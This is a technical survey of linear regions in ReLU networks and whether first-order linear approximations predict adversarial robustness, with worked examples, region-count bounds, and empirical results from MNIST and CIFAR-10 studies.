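# Linear regions and local linear approximations as predictors of neural network robustness

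## What are linear regions, and what does a linear approximation claim?

A linear region of a neural network is a connected piece of its input space on which the network computes a single linear function. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), among the most common components in deep learning, divide their input space into finitely many such regions. Robustness is a separate property. A model is robust at an input if small changes to that input do not change its correct answer. Image classifiers often lack robustness. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) give the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda a wombat after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice.

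Linear regions are relevant to robustness because a simple formula gives the smallest input change that flips a linear classifier's predicted class, and a ReLU network is linear around almost every input. Applying the formula to the network's gradient at an input might therefore show whether that input is fragile. The result is sometimes exact, but it can also be wrong by a factor of two or predict a flip that never happens. A function of one variable is enough to show why.

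### From ReLU units to linear pieces

A neuron, or unit, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. ReLU is the activation function max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A feedforward network arranges its units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a classifier, the last layer has no ReLU and produces one raw score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

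For any given input, each ReLU is either on (its weighted sum is positive) or off. The full record of which units are on is the activation pattern of that input. Fix the pattern and the nonlinearity disappears, because a unit that is on multiplies its sum by one and a unit that is off multiplies it by zero. With two hidden layers the network is

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's are weight matrices, the b's are biases, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of ones and zeros that hold the pattern. As long as D₁ and D₂ do not change, multiplying everything out leaves f(x) = Vx + a, with one matrix V and one vector a. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, note that a single pass through the network suffices to compute V and a. (A function with a constant term is strictly "affine". Most of the literature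 writes "linear" anyway.)

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(y) and r = ReLU(−y). The second layer computes ReLU(−p + q − r), ReLU(q) and ReLU(r), and the output is the first of these minus the second plus the third. When y > x > 0, we have p = x, q = y and r = 0, so the second layer gives y − x, y and 0, and the output is (y − x) − y = −x. When x > y > 0, the first unit of the second layer outputs 0 and the network's output is −y. The two formulas agree on the diagonal x = y, so the function has a kink there but no jump.

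This network has seven activation patterns. Two occur only along a single ray and fill no area. The other five fill the plane, but three of them are side by side and give the same output, −y, so the plane contains only three linear regions. The −y region, made up of the lower half-plane and a wedge above it, is not convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the set of inputs sharing one activation pattern, known in the literature as an activation region, is always convex.

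Stargalla and colleagues find six definitions of "linear region" in use, no two equivalent. Some depend on the on/off states of the units, and others only on the function the network computes. For the network above, the definitions give counts of seven, five, four and three. In this report, a linear region is a maximal connected piece of the input space on which the network computes one linear function. The standard construction, given by Hanin and Rolnick, removes every point where the gradient is discontinuous and takes the connected components of what remains. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions.

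Researchers mostly record activation patterns, which are easy to read off, and treat activation regions and linear regions as the same. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, explicitly assume that two activation regions whose patterns differ in one unit never share a slope, and they describe this as true for all but a measure-zero set of weights. That seems slightly too strong. If every unit in some layer is off over part of the input space, units in earlier layers can switch there without affecting the output, and a small change to the weights does not always change this. Hanin and Rolnick mention this case and claim only that most activation regions lie in different linear regions, which is safer and enough for most purposes.

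Each unit contributes one boundary, the set of inputs where its weighted sum is zero. In the first hidden layer, these boundaries are flat hyperplanes. In later layers, they can bend, but only where they meet a boundary from an earlier layer. Counting the regions exactly is infeasible for large networks. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all solutions of a typical hard search problem) under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer.

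### The linear approximation

The input gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to the input. For several outputs, this derivative is a matrix called the Jacobian, which equals V inside a linear region. The output of most interest for robustness is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer, and inputs with a margin of zero form the decision boundary.

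Write m(x) for the margin and δ for a change to the input. The linear approximation is the first-order Taylor prediction

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ.

If x + δ lies in the same linear region as x, and the same rival class still has the highest score among the rivals, the formula is exact. Past the region's boundary, it is an extrapolation. The linearization error is the absolute difference between the actual and predicted changes. For a ReLU network's scores, this error is zero up to the first boundary, and after that it depends on the regions beyond.

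Many current networks have no exact linear regions. Smooth activation functions such as tanh are curved everywhere except at isolated points, so a network that uses them is not exactly linear on any neighbourhood. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, would lack linear regions even with ReLU units, because their attention layers compute weights from the input and multiply them by other quantities computed from the same input, and such a product is not piecewise linear. (Because text is discrete, the gradient for these models is taken with respect to the vectors that represent the words.) For networks without linear regions, "locally linear" can only mean that the linearization error is small over the distances of interest. Where second derivatives exist, this error is at most half the largest curvature along the step times the squared length of the step.

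Region counting has a rough analogue for smooth units. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) counted how often tanh units crossed zero, and they report that this count was qualitatively similar to the one for piecewise linear units. The count is only a proxy, because a tanh network is not guaranteed to be close to linear between two crossings.

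### From the gradient to a distance

The linear approximation gives an estimate of how far an input is from being misclassified. The estimate is the size of the smallest δ that makes the right-hand side of the formula zero. Size is measured with a norm, and two norms are standard in this field. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The l∞ norm (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an l∞ limit of 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 at once.

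The first-order distance estimate is the margin divided by a norm of its gradient, m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the one that measures the perturbation. This is l2 for l2 perturbations and l1, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, for l∞ perturbations. Every entry counts in the l∞ case because the perturbation can move every coordinate at once. Suppose the margin is 1.4 and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's l2 norm is 5, so the l2 estimate is 1.4/5 = 0.28. Its l1 norm is 7, so the l∞ estimate is 1.4/7 = 0.2, and moving both coordinates down by 0.2 lowers the linear prediction by 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4.

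With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest decision boundary, because another class may have a lower score that rises faster. Croce and colleagues therefore compute the ratio for every other class and keep the minimum.

An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to cause an error. Petersen and Zech require that the changed input lie within a set distance of the original, that a reliable judge such as a human would still give both the same label, and that the model classify the original correctly and the changed version wrongly. Without the second condition, a change that altered the input's true label would count against the model.

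The standard ways to find such perturbations all use gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss at the input and moves every coordinate by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, show that among perturbations with l∞ norm at most ε, the one that most reduces the linear approximation of the margin is −ε times the sign of the margin's gradient. Maximising the linear approximation of the training loss under the same constraint gives FGSM. The attack is therefore optimal against a linear function, but Balda and colleagues note that it may fail to change a real network's answer, because it fixes the size of the step without requiring the answer to change. They obtain another known attack, DeepFool, by finding the smallest perturbation that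 flips the answer under the linear approximation. DeepFool takes a step whose length is the first-order distance estimate, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Whenever a step leaves the permitted ball around the original input, PGD moves back to the nearest point in the ball. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD adjust as the slope changes, whereas FGSM uses the gradient at the original input for the whole distance. Adversarial training trains the model on the perturbed inputs that such attacks produce, paired with their correct labels.

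Corruption is damage that nobody designed to fool the model, such as sensor noise, blur, a misspelling or a deleted word. It needs separate treatment from adversarial perturbations because, as Balda and colleagues point out, networks can withstand random noise and still fail under adversarial perturbations. Even a linear function behaves this way, because an adversarial step goes along the gradient, while a random step in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it. One early and disputed explanation of adversarial examples builds on that fact.

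### When the distance estimate is exact

Croce and colleagues show that the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is exact if it is no larger than the distance from the input to the edge of its activation region. In that case the nearest crossing point lies inside the region, where the linear formula equals the network's output, and any crossing outside is no closer. They compute the distance to the region's edge with the same kind of ratio as before, dividing the absolute value of each hidden unit's weighted sum by the dual norm of that sum's gradient and taking the smallest result over all units.

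If the first-order estimate is larger than the distance to the edge of the linear region, the guarantee extends only to the edge. The prediction cannot change before then, so the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. The estimate itself is then neither a lower nor an upper bound. Balda and colleagues write that an adversarial perturbation should have at least the norm that the ratio gives, but their theorem proves this only for the linearized problem.

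A large linear region can help either an attacker or a defender. Petersen and Zech prove that if the region around an input extends farther than the first-order distance estimate, and the true label does not change over that distance, then a step just past the estimate along the gradient is an adversarial example. For Croce and colleagues, a large region makes a robustness guarantee possible. The two results are compatible because both rely on the linear formula, which can be trusted inside the region. Inside the region, how far an input is from being misclassified depends on the size of the margin relative to its gradient.

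### Number, steepness and change of slope

Discussions of "how nonlinear" or "how sensitive" a network is tend to run together three quantities that can vary independently.

One is the number of regions, or the region density, which is how many boundaries an input crosses per unit of distance. Novak and colleagues estimated it by sliding a test image sideways through pixel space and counting how often units switched on or off. Researchers have long used the count to measure what a network can express, and *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) still does, along with the volume and shape of each region. But a count contains no information about the functions on either side of a boundary.

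The number of linear regions does not determine how steep a function is within them, since a function with only one region can be arbitrarily steep. Novak and colleagues measure steepness by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They show that if each input coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise of small variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared norm. Steepness alone does not determine robustness, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the gradient ten times larger but leaves every answer and every distance to the decision boundary unchanged, as the margin also grows tenfold.

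The change in slope from one region to the next is the piecewise linear counterpart of curvature. Novak and colleagues write it as a sum of the differences between successive Jacobians along a path, but they count region changes instead, partly because the sum takes a lot of computation. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, argue that this substitution can mislead. Many neighbouring regions in a large network may compute almost the same function, so the count can be high even where the graph is almost straight. Their alternative, absolute deviation, is the total gap along a path between the network's output and a straight line joining its outputs at the two ends. When they trained image classifiers of increasing width on partly mislabelled data, region density rose steadily but absolute deviation fell again for the widest models, so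 whether a bigger network counts as more nonlinear can depend on the measure.

### Three scores with the same gradient

A one-input example keeps these quantities apart. Let the number x be the whole input, and let a positive score mean a correct answer. Compare

(a) 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1),
(b) 2 − ReLU(x) − 0.05 ReLU(x − 1),
(c) 2 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 0.5, all three functions have a score of 1.5 and a slope of −1. Each function has three linear regions, and the one containing x = 0.5 runs from 0 to 1, so the nearest boundary is 0.5 away. For x < 0 every score is a constant 2, so a score can fall to 0 only to the right of x = 0.5. The first-order distance estimate is 1.5/1 = 1.5 for all three.

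| Score | Slope beyond x = 1 | Score at x = 1.5 | Linearization error at x = 1.5 | First-order distance estimate | True distance to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | −4 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (b) | −1.05 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 1.5 | about 1.45 |
| (c) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | never reaches zero |

At the boundary x = 1, all three scores have fallen to 1. Beyond it, score (a) drops four times as fast as before and reaches zero at x = 1.25, half the estimated distance from the input. Score (b) barely changes slope, so the estimated distance is about 3 percent too high. Score (c) stays at 1. An attacker who can move the input by 1 succeeds against (a) and fails against the other two, although the linear approximation predicts a score of 0.5 for all three.

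The gradient at the starting point and the size of its region are the same in all these cases, so neither can distinguish them. The number of regions cannot distinguish them either. The distance to the region's edge gives a valid guarantee for each score, but that guarantee is always 0.5, which is very loose for (b) and (c).

The change of slope at x = 1 does distinguish the three cases. It is 3 in (a), 0.05 in (b) and 1 in (c). Absolute deviation between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 ranks them the same way, at 0.375, 0.00625 and 0.125. By either measure (c) is much more nonlinear than (b), yet only (c) never fails, because its bend points away from the decision boundary. The size of a bend therefore indicates how wrong the linear approximation may be, but not whether the error makes the model safer or more fragile.

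All of this depends on the decision boundary lying outside the starting region. If we replace the constant 2 with 0.8 in each formula, the score at x = 0.5 becomes 0.3. All three functions then reach zero at x = 0.8, before any of them bends, so the first-order distance estimate of 0.3 is exact for each.

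## How many linear regions does a trained network have near its data?

In small image classifiers, a straight line through the input space crosses roughly as many linear regions as the network has units. The same networks could produce far more regions with other weights. A small perturbation can still cross several boundaries, so even when the count is low, the linear approximation may not be exact over the distances that matter for robustness.

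### How depth can multiply regions

A ReLU network with N units has at most 2^N linear regions, because its units have 2^N on/off patterns. With one hidden layer and few inputs, the limit is much lower. Each unit cuts the input space along one hyperplane, and N hyperplanes in n dimensions produce at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) pieces, where C(N,j) is the number of ways to choose j hyperplanes out of N. For 64 units and two inputs, the limit is 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081.

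Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that deeper networks can exceed this number by folding the input space. Two units are enough to make a fold. Take

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then returns to 0. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6, so the later layers give the same output for both. Applying t again in a second layer adds a kink in each half of the interval, so t(t(x)) has four linear pieces. With k such layers, 2k units produce 2^k pieces, while a single layer of 2k units can produce at most 2k + 1.

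The general construction divides each layer's units among the inputs and folds every coordinate separately. For L hidden layers of w units each, with w no smaller than the number of inputs n, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊w/n⌋^(n(L−1)) × [C(w,0) + C(w,1) + … + C(w,n)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If we arrange the 64 units as four layers of 16, this comes to 64 × 64 × 64 × 137, or about 36 million.

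Depth has this advantage only when there are enough units. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that if the inputs outnumber the units, a network with one hidden layer has a larger maximum number of linear regions than a deep one. A 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs, so this result applies to many of the small classifiers in this literature.

### What random weights produce

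Folding needs precise weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a known construction that makes a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units. The number of linear pieces dropped sharply. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights destroys no region, so random weights have some chance of matching any particular construction, though they added that this chance may be very small.

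Hanin and Rolnick show that for random weights, such as those a network has before training, the expected number of regions on a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, with no additional factor for depth. A unit creates many boundaries along a line only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times, which requires either very large gradients or gradients and a bias that happen to fit together. Ordinary random weights rarely provide either, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of boundaries.

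In their other 2019 paper, on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result from lines to volumes. Their theorem covers a feedforward ReLU network with N units, n inputs, one output and no shared weights. The weights and biases are random and satisfy four conditions:

1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any set of biases has a density, given all the weights and the other biases.
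3. There is a constant C_grad such that, for every unit z, every input x and every m ≥ 1, the expected value of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m. Here z(x) is the unit's weighted sum.
4. There is a constant C_bias such that the density in condition 2, for any k biases, is never above C_bias^k.

Then there are numbers δ₀ and T, which depend on C_grad and C_bias, such that in every cube with sides longer than δ₀ the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

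(TN)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

The bound also holds for linear regions, because they never outnumber activation regions. With the constant T set to one, 64 units and two inputs give a bound of 64²/2 = 2,048, far below the 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible on/off patterns. The bound is also close to 2,081, the maximum for a single layer, which fits the paper's conclusion that a typical deep network divides its input space about as finely as a shallow one with the same number of units. Depth can still affect the bound through C_grad, which at initialization depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths and stays small in wide networks.

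The theorem has gaps that matter for image classifiers. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, reuse the same weights across the picture. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them but did not verify it. A bigger problem is that the second line of the bound allows 2^192 regions for a network of 192 units and 784 inputs, which is the trivial maximum. A random network with 192 units in one hidden layer reaches that number, because 192 hyperplanes in general position in 784 dimensions produce every possible combination of sides. So when researchers report that such a classifier has few regions, they mean few on a line or a plane through the input space. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even approximating the count over the full space is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, under most of their six definitions.

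### Counts during training

The theorem does not guarantee that C_grad and C_bias stay bounded as training changes the weights. The evidence that trained networks keep roughly their initial number of regions is experimental.

Most of the evidence comes from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on it to test accuracies between 95 and 98 percent. The networks began with about one region per unit on lines through the origin and a random training image. That number fell slightly early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small constant factor of its initial value. The count on planes through the origin and two training images began near half the square of the number of units and changed in the same way. A network of 192 units had on the order of 40,000 regions in a square around three training images.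 Sotoudeh and Thakur counted thousands of linear pieces on the line from a black image to a test image.

To test whether a harder task than MNIST would force a network to create more regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained a 96-unit network to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions started at the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 and grew more when the network had more to memorize, but never exceeded a small multiple of the starting value. With the most points, the network essentially failed to learn.

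*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions exactly along a line for networks of 160, 192 and 384 units, then divides the average count by an upper bound, the product of (width + 1) over the layers. For three layers of 64 units, the bound is 65³ = 274,625. At one region per unit, such a network would have 192 regions on the line, or 0.07 percent of the bound. The paper reports that networks use fewer regions as the task becomes more complex. This seems to conflict with the slight increase under memorization, although Hanin and Rolnick's most demanding task also broke the upward trend.

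*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that trained networks with one hidden layer can have far fewer occupied activation patterns (those produced by at least one data point) than hidden units. This count cannot exceed the number of data points and omits the regions between them that contain no data, so it is a poor guide to which regions a perturbation will cross.

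### Three meanings of "sparse"

Someone who says that a network's linear regions are sparse could mean that

- the regions are few compared with the maximum;
- a path near the data crosses few boundaries per unit of distance; or
- the region around an input is large compared with the perturbation of interest.

The linear formula is exact over the whole perturbation only if the region is larger than the perturbation. A network can have far fewer regions than the maximum and still have regions smaller than this. Suppose a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units has 1,000 regions, one per unit, on a line segment of length 1. The bound in *Expressivity Saturation* gives a maximum of 101^10, or about 10^20. The average region is 0.001 long, so a perturbation of 0.01 crosses about ten boundaries. If we doubled the width of every layer and still had one region per unit, the average region would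 be half as long, even though the count would be an even smaller fraction of the maximum.

For a network with 784 inputs and three layers of 1,024 units, Hanin and Rolnick's expression for the expected number of regions is about 10^804 when T is set to one, while the number of on/off patterns is about 10^925. The expected count is smaller by a factor of roughly 10^121, but it still isn't useful for estimating the size of any one region.

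Hanin and Rolnick also measured that size directly, by computing the distance to the nearest region boundary from 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance per pixel as the MNIST images. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, which is between 0.002 and 0.008 for N = 192 units. A perturbation that changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an l2 length of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. That is at least 35 times the average distance to the nearest boundary if Hanin and Rolnick's pixels were on the same scale. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude in the one network whose full distribution they plotted, so the average describes few inputs well.

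This comparison overstates how quickly a perturbation leaves its region, because the nearest boundary may lie in a different direction from the perturbation. The size of the error depends on the region's shape.

### Narrow regions that reach far

In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) studied the shapes of individual regions. Their MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and took pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1. The activation region around an image is the set of points that satisfy 3,072 inequalities, one for each unit, and another 1,568 that keep the pixels in range. Zhang and Wu measured how narrow a region is by the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it.

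One experiment compared plain networks with networks trained using batch normalization or dropout. Batch normalization gives the inputs to each layer's activation functions a standard mean and spread, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. All the networks had test accuracy between 97.5 and 98.3 percent, but their linear regions differed a great deal. Batch normalization produced the narrowest regions overall. Dropout mainly narrowed the regions at the boundary between a test image and the average image of another class.

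For 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu also searched each image's region for ten points, one per class, where the network was most confident in that class. They recorded how many classes the network predicted somewhere in the region, and the distance from the test image to the farthest of the ten points. They repeated this with small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes.

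| Networks and learning rate | Average per region | Plain | Batch normalization | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.001 | Classes predicted | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| | Farthest point | 26.35 | 14.90 | 25.28 |
| MNIST, 0.0001 | Classes predicted | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |
| | Farthest point | 23.81 | 7.61 | 25.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | Classes predicted | 7.81 | 9.98 | 2.90 |
| | Farthest point | 27.08 | 20.85 | 25.25 |

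Opposite corners of the MNIST pixel range are 56 apart, so a region that reaches 24 from the test image extends across a large part of the input space. The region can still be very thin in other directions. A random step and a step along the gradient may therefore leave it after very different distances.

Surprisingly, with the lower learning rate, the plain MNIST network predicted almost nine of the ten digits inside a single linear region. Zhang and Wu take this as evidence against Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that two points in the same region are unlikely to receive different classes. I think the conflict is less sharp than that, because Hanin and Rolnick's argument concerned points closer together than the typical distance to a boundary, which is a few thousandths in their networks. The points in Zhang and Wu's search could be more than 20 apart. Their result does show that two points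 in the same region can't be assumed to receive the same class.

Zhang and Wu used PGD to find an adversarial example for each test image, then examined the linear region where the network's prediction changed on the way to that example. These regions were about as narrow as the ones around ordinary test images, so attacks did not seem to depend on unusually fragmented parts of the input space. Zhang and Wu also computed the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores, and compared its direction at a test image with its direction in regions up to 0.2 away. The directions were usually similar, so crossing from one region to another often changed the function only a little. This is consistent with the warning by Gamba and colleagues against treating the number of regions as a measure of nonlinearity.

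### Near the data and away from it

Novak and colleagues counted region changes along three kinds of ellipse through the input space of an MNIST network that classified every training image correctly. The first kind was random and almost certainly passed far from any real image. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the third through three of the same digit, where the points in between look more like real digits. The network changed regions less often near the training images than away from them. In a two-dimensional plot of the last hidden layer's boundaries, the training images also lay in areas with few boundaries.

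Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, report the opposite, finding more regions around training images than around arbitrary points. Their method calculates, layer by layer, how far each unit's weighted sum could move within a ball around an input. If C units might switch on or off, the ball contains at most 2^C regions. They applied the method to networks with two or three hidden layers that distinguished the digits 0 and 4 in images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels, using balls of radius 0.4. They compared 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images.

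I give more weight to Novak and colleagues because they counted actual switches, while Zhu and colleagues computed an upper bound. The bound is exact when no unit can switch, but it can be very loose otherwise. For example, ten parallel cuts through a ball make 11 regions, but the bound would be 1,024. Brightness may also have affected the comparison. Random images usually have larger pixel values than digits on a black background, which puts them farther from the origin. In a network with small biases, the regions widen with distance from the origin, so a ball of fixed radius meets fewer boundaries farther out.

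The contrast also depends on the measure. When Hanin and Rolnick replaced their random points with training or test images, the distances to the nearest boundary were similar. They measured only the closest boundary in any direction, whereas Novak and colleagues counted all the switches along a path.

More recent work suggests that no single density describes a trained network. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) counts unit switches on straight segments between held-out data points. Before training, a formula for random weights predicts these counts accurately. How the counts change after training depends strongly on whether a segment joins points of the same class, joins points of different classes, or leaves the area where the data lie.

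The number of regions also depends on the training objective. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares several objectives on Moons, a toy dataset of points in the plane. An ordinary classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones. A network trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns without labels from a version of itself, had the largest regions on average. The counts come from a grid of sample points, so they can miss regions smaller than the grid spacing.

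### Transformers

For transformers, the 2026 literature has mostly returned to the maximum number of linear regions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that this maximum grows exponentially with depth. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds for an idealized piecewise linear transformer, in which the highest-scoring position receives all the attention. Its lower bound uses the same folding mechanism as the proof by Montúfar and colleagues. Neither theorem gives the number of regions in a trained language model, and the experience with ReLU networks is a reason not to infer that number from the maximum. Standard attention also has no exact linear regions.

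## How far from an input does the linear approximation stay accurate?

The linear approximation of a ReLU network is exact up to the boundary of the linear region that contains the input, and a short formula gives the distance to that boundary. This distance is tiny in ordinary trained networks. Beyond it, accuracy depends on how much the slope changes at each boundary and whether those changes cancel, so the approximation can stay useful across many boundaries or fail at the first.

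### The distance to the edge

As long as no unit switches, every unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the input. For unit j,

z_j(x + δ) = z_j(x) + ∇z_j(x)·δ,

and the unit switches where this reaches zero. The shortest step that gets there runs along the gradient or directly against it, and its l2 length is |z_j(x)|/‖∇z_j(x)‖₂. The distance from x to the edge of its activation region is the smallest of these lengths over all hidden units:

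r(x) = min_j |z_j(x)| / ‖∇z_j(x)‖₂.

The ratio for a unit in a later layer may be wrong, because an earlier unit may switch first and change the later unit's gradient. The minimum over all units is still correct, because no gradient changes before the first unit switches. For l∞ perturbations, the denominator is again the l1 norm.

The two-input network of Stargalla and colleagues provides a check. At the input (2, 3), the first-layer units have weighted sums of 2, 3 and −3, all with gradients of length 1. The first unit of the second layer has the weighted sum y − x = 1 and the gradient (−1, 1), so its ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. No other unit has a smaller ratio, so the nearest boundary is the diagonal y = x. In the l∞ norm the distance is 1/2, and raising x by 0.5 while lowering y by 0.5 reaches the diagonal.

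At (3, 1), the formula gives r = 1 because the horizontal axis is one unit away. But this network computes −y on both sides of that axis, so the linear approximation is exact up to the diagonal, 1.41 units away. In general, r is a lower bound on the distance to the edge of the linear region.

### Measuring and enlarging the region

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, computed r for trained networks and then trained networks to have a larger r. They wanted stable gradients because many methods for explaining predictions rely on the gradient. This aim differs from resisting attacks, since a stable gradient can still be very steep.

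One forward pass gives all the weighted sums. The gradients take more computation, because back-propagation, the standard way of computing derivatives, would have to run once for each hidden unit. Lee and colleagues avoid this by freezing the activation pattern, which makes the network linear. They feed the frozen network an input of all zeros and another with a one in coordinate k and zeros elsewhere. The difference in each unit's value between the two passes is that unit's derivative with respect to coordinate k. An input with D coordinates needs D + 1 forward passes, which can run in parallel. In their MNIST test, a training step was about 12 times faster with this method than with back-propagation.

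Maximising r directly worked poorly as a training objective, because r depends on one unit at a time and its ratio is hard to optimise. Lee and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each unit,

‖∇z_j(x)‖₂² + C·max(0, 1 − |z_j(x)|).

The first term shrinks the denominators in the formula for r. The second discourages weighted sums close to zero, where a unit is close to switching. The table gives the results for fully connected networks on MNIST, with distances in the l2 norm.

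| Training | Test accuracy | Median r | Largest r | Distinct linear regions among 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| Penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| Penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median distance grew 15-fold with no loss of accuracy and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 still moves the input about nine times as far as the largest median distance. Images that shared a region always showed the same digit in the second network, but some regions in the third contained different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7.

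The gains were smaller in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, with more than 268,000 input values per image. Calculating r at this size required too much computation, so they let every pixel change by up to 8/256 and measured how much the gradient of the correct class's score changed. For the median image, the penalty reduced both the average change and the largest change they could find by about 6 percent. The largest changes also had little to do with errors, since the altered versions that produced them changed the predicted class for only 40 of 1,024 images with the penalty and 42 without it.

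These experiments used different networks and measures, so the 15-fold and 6 percent figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a larger linear region around an input does not guarantee a much steadier gradient farther away, after crossing many region boundaries.

### What happens past the first boundary

Let f be any one output, such as the margin. The change in f is the slope added up along the path from x to x + δ:

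f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt.

The linear approximation uses the gradient at x for the whole path. The linearization error is therefore

|∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x)]·δ dt|.

In a ReLU network, the slope changes only at boundaries. Suppose the path crosses them at fractions t₁, …, t_k of its length, and the slope along the path changes by s₁, …, s_k. Each change lasts for the rest of the path, so the error is

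|(1 − t₁)s₁ + … + (1 − t_k)s_k|.

A change of slope causes more error the earlier it occurs in the step. In score (a), for example, a slope change of −3 halfway along the step gave an error of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The number of boundaries a path crosses has little to do with the approximation's error. If a path of length 1 crosses 100 evenly spaced boundaries, the last at its end, and the slope changes alternate between +0.1 and −0.1, the error at the end is 0.05. If all 100 changes are +0.1, the error is 4.95. A path with a single boundary a tenth of the way along and a slope change of 1 has an error of 0.9, which is 18 times that of the alternating path.

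The direction of each bend depends on the unit that causes it. ReLU bends upward at zero, so whether a unit switches on or off, the slope of f changes by

(derivative of f with respect to the unit's output) × |∇z_j·δ|.

Bends tend to cancel when a path crosses some units that raise f and others that lower it. Steep units tend to make the approximation less accurate because their boundaries are close and their bends are large. The margin also bends when a new class becomes the highest-scoring rival. These bends never cancel each other, because the new rival's score is gaining on the old rival's at that point, so the slope of the margin always drops.

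For a smooth network, the sum becomes an integral over the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives:

|∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(x + tδ)δ dt|.

For a short step δ, the error of the linear approximation is about half of |δᵀH(x)δ|, where H(x) is the Hessian at the input x. The predicted change is proportional to the length of the step and the error to its square, so the relative error grows with length. In a direction with slope g and curvature h, the error reaches a fraction η of the predicted change at a length of about 2η|g|/|h|. With a slope of 5 and a curvature of 2, the error stays within 10 percent of the predicted change for steps up to about 0.5. Where the slope is close to zero, even slight curvature makes the relative error large within a very short step.

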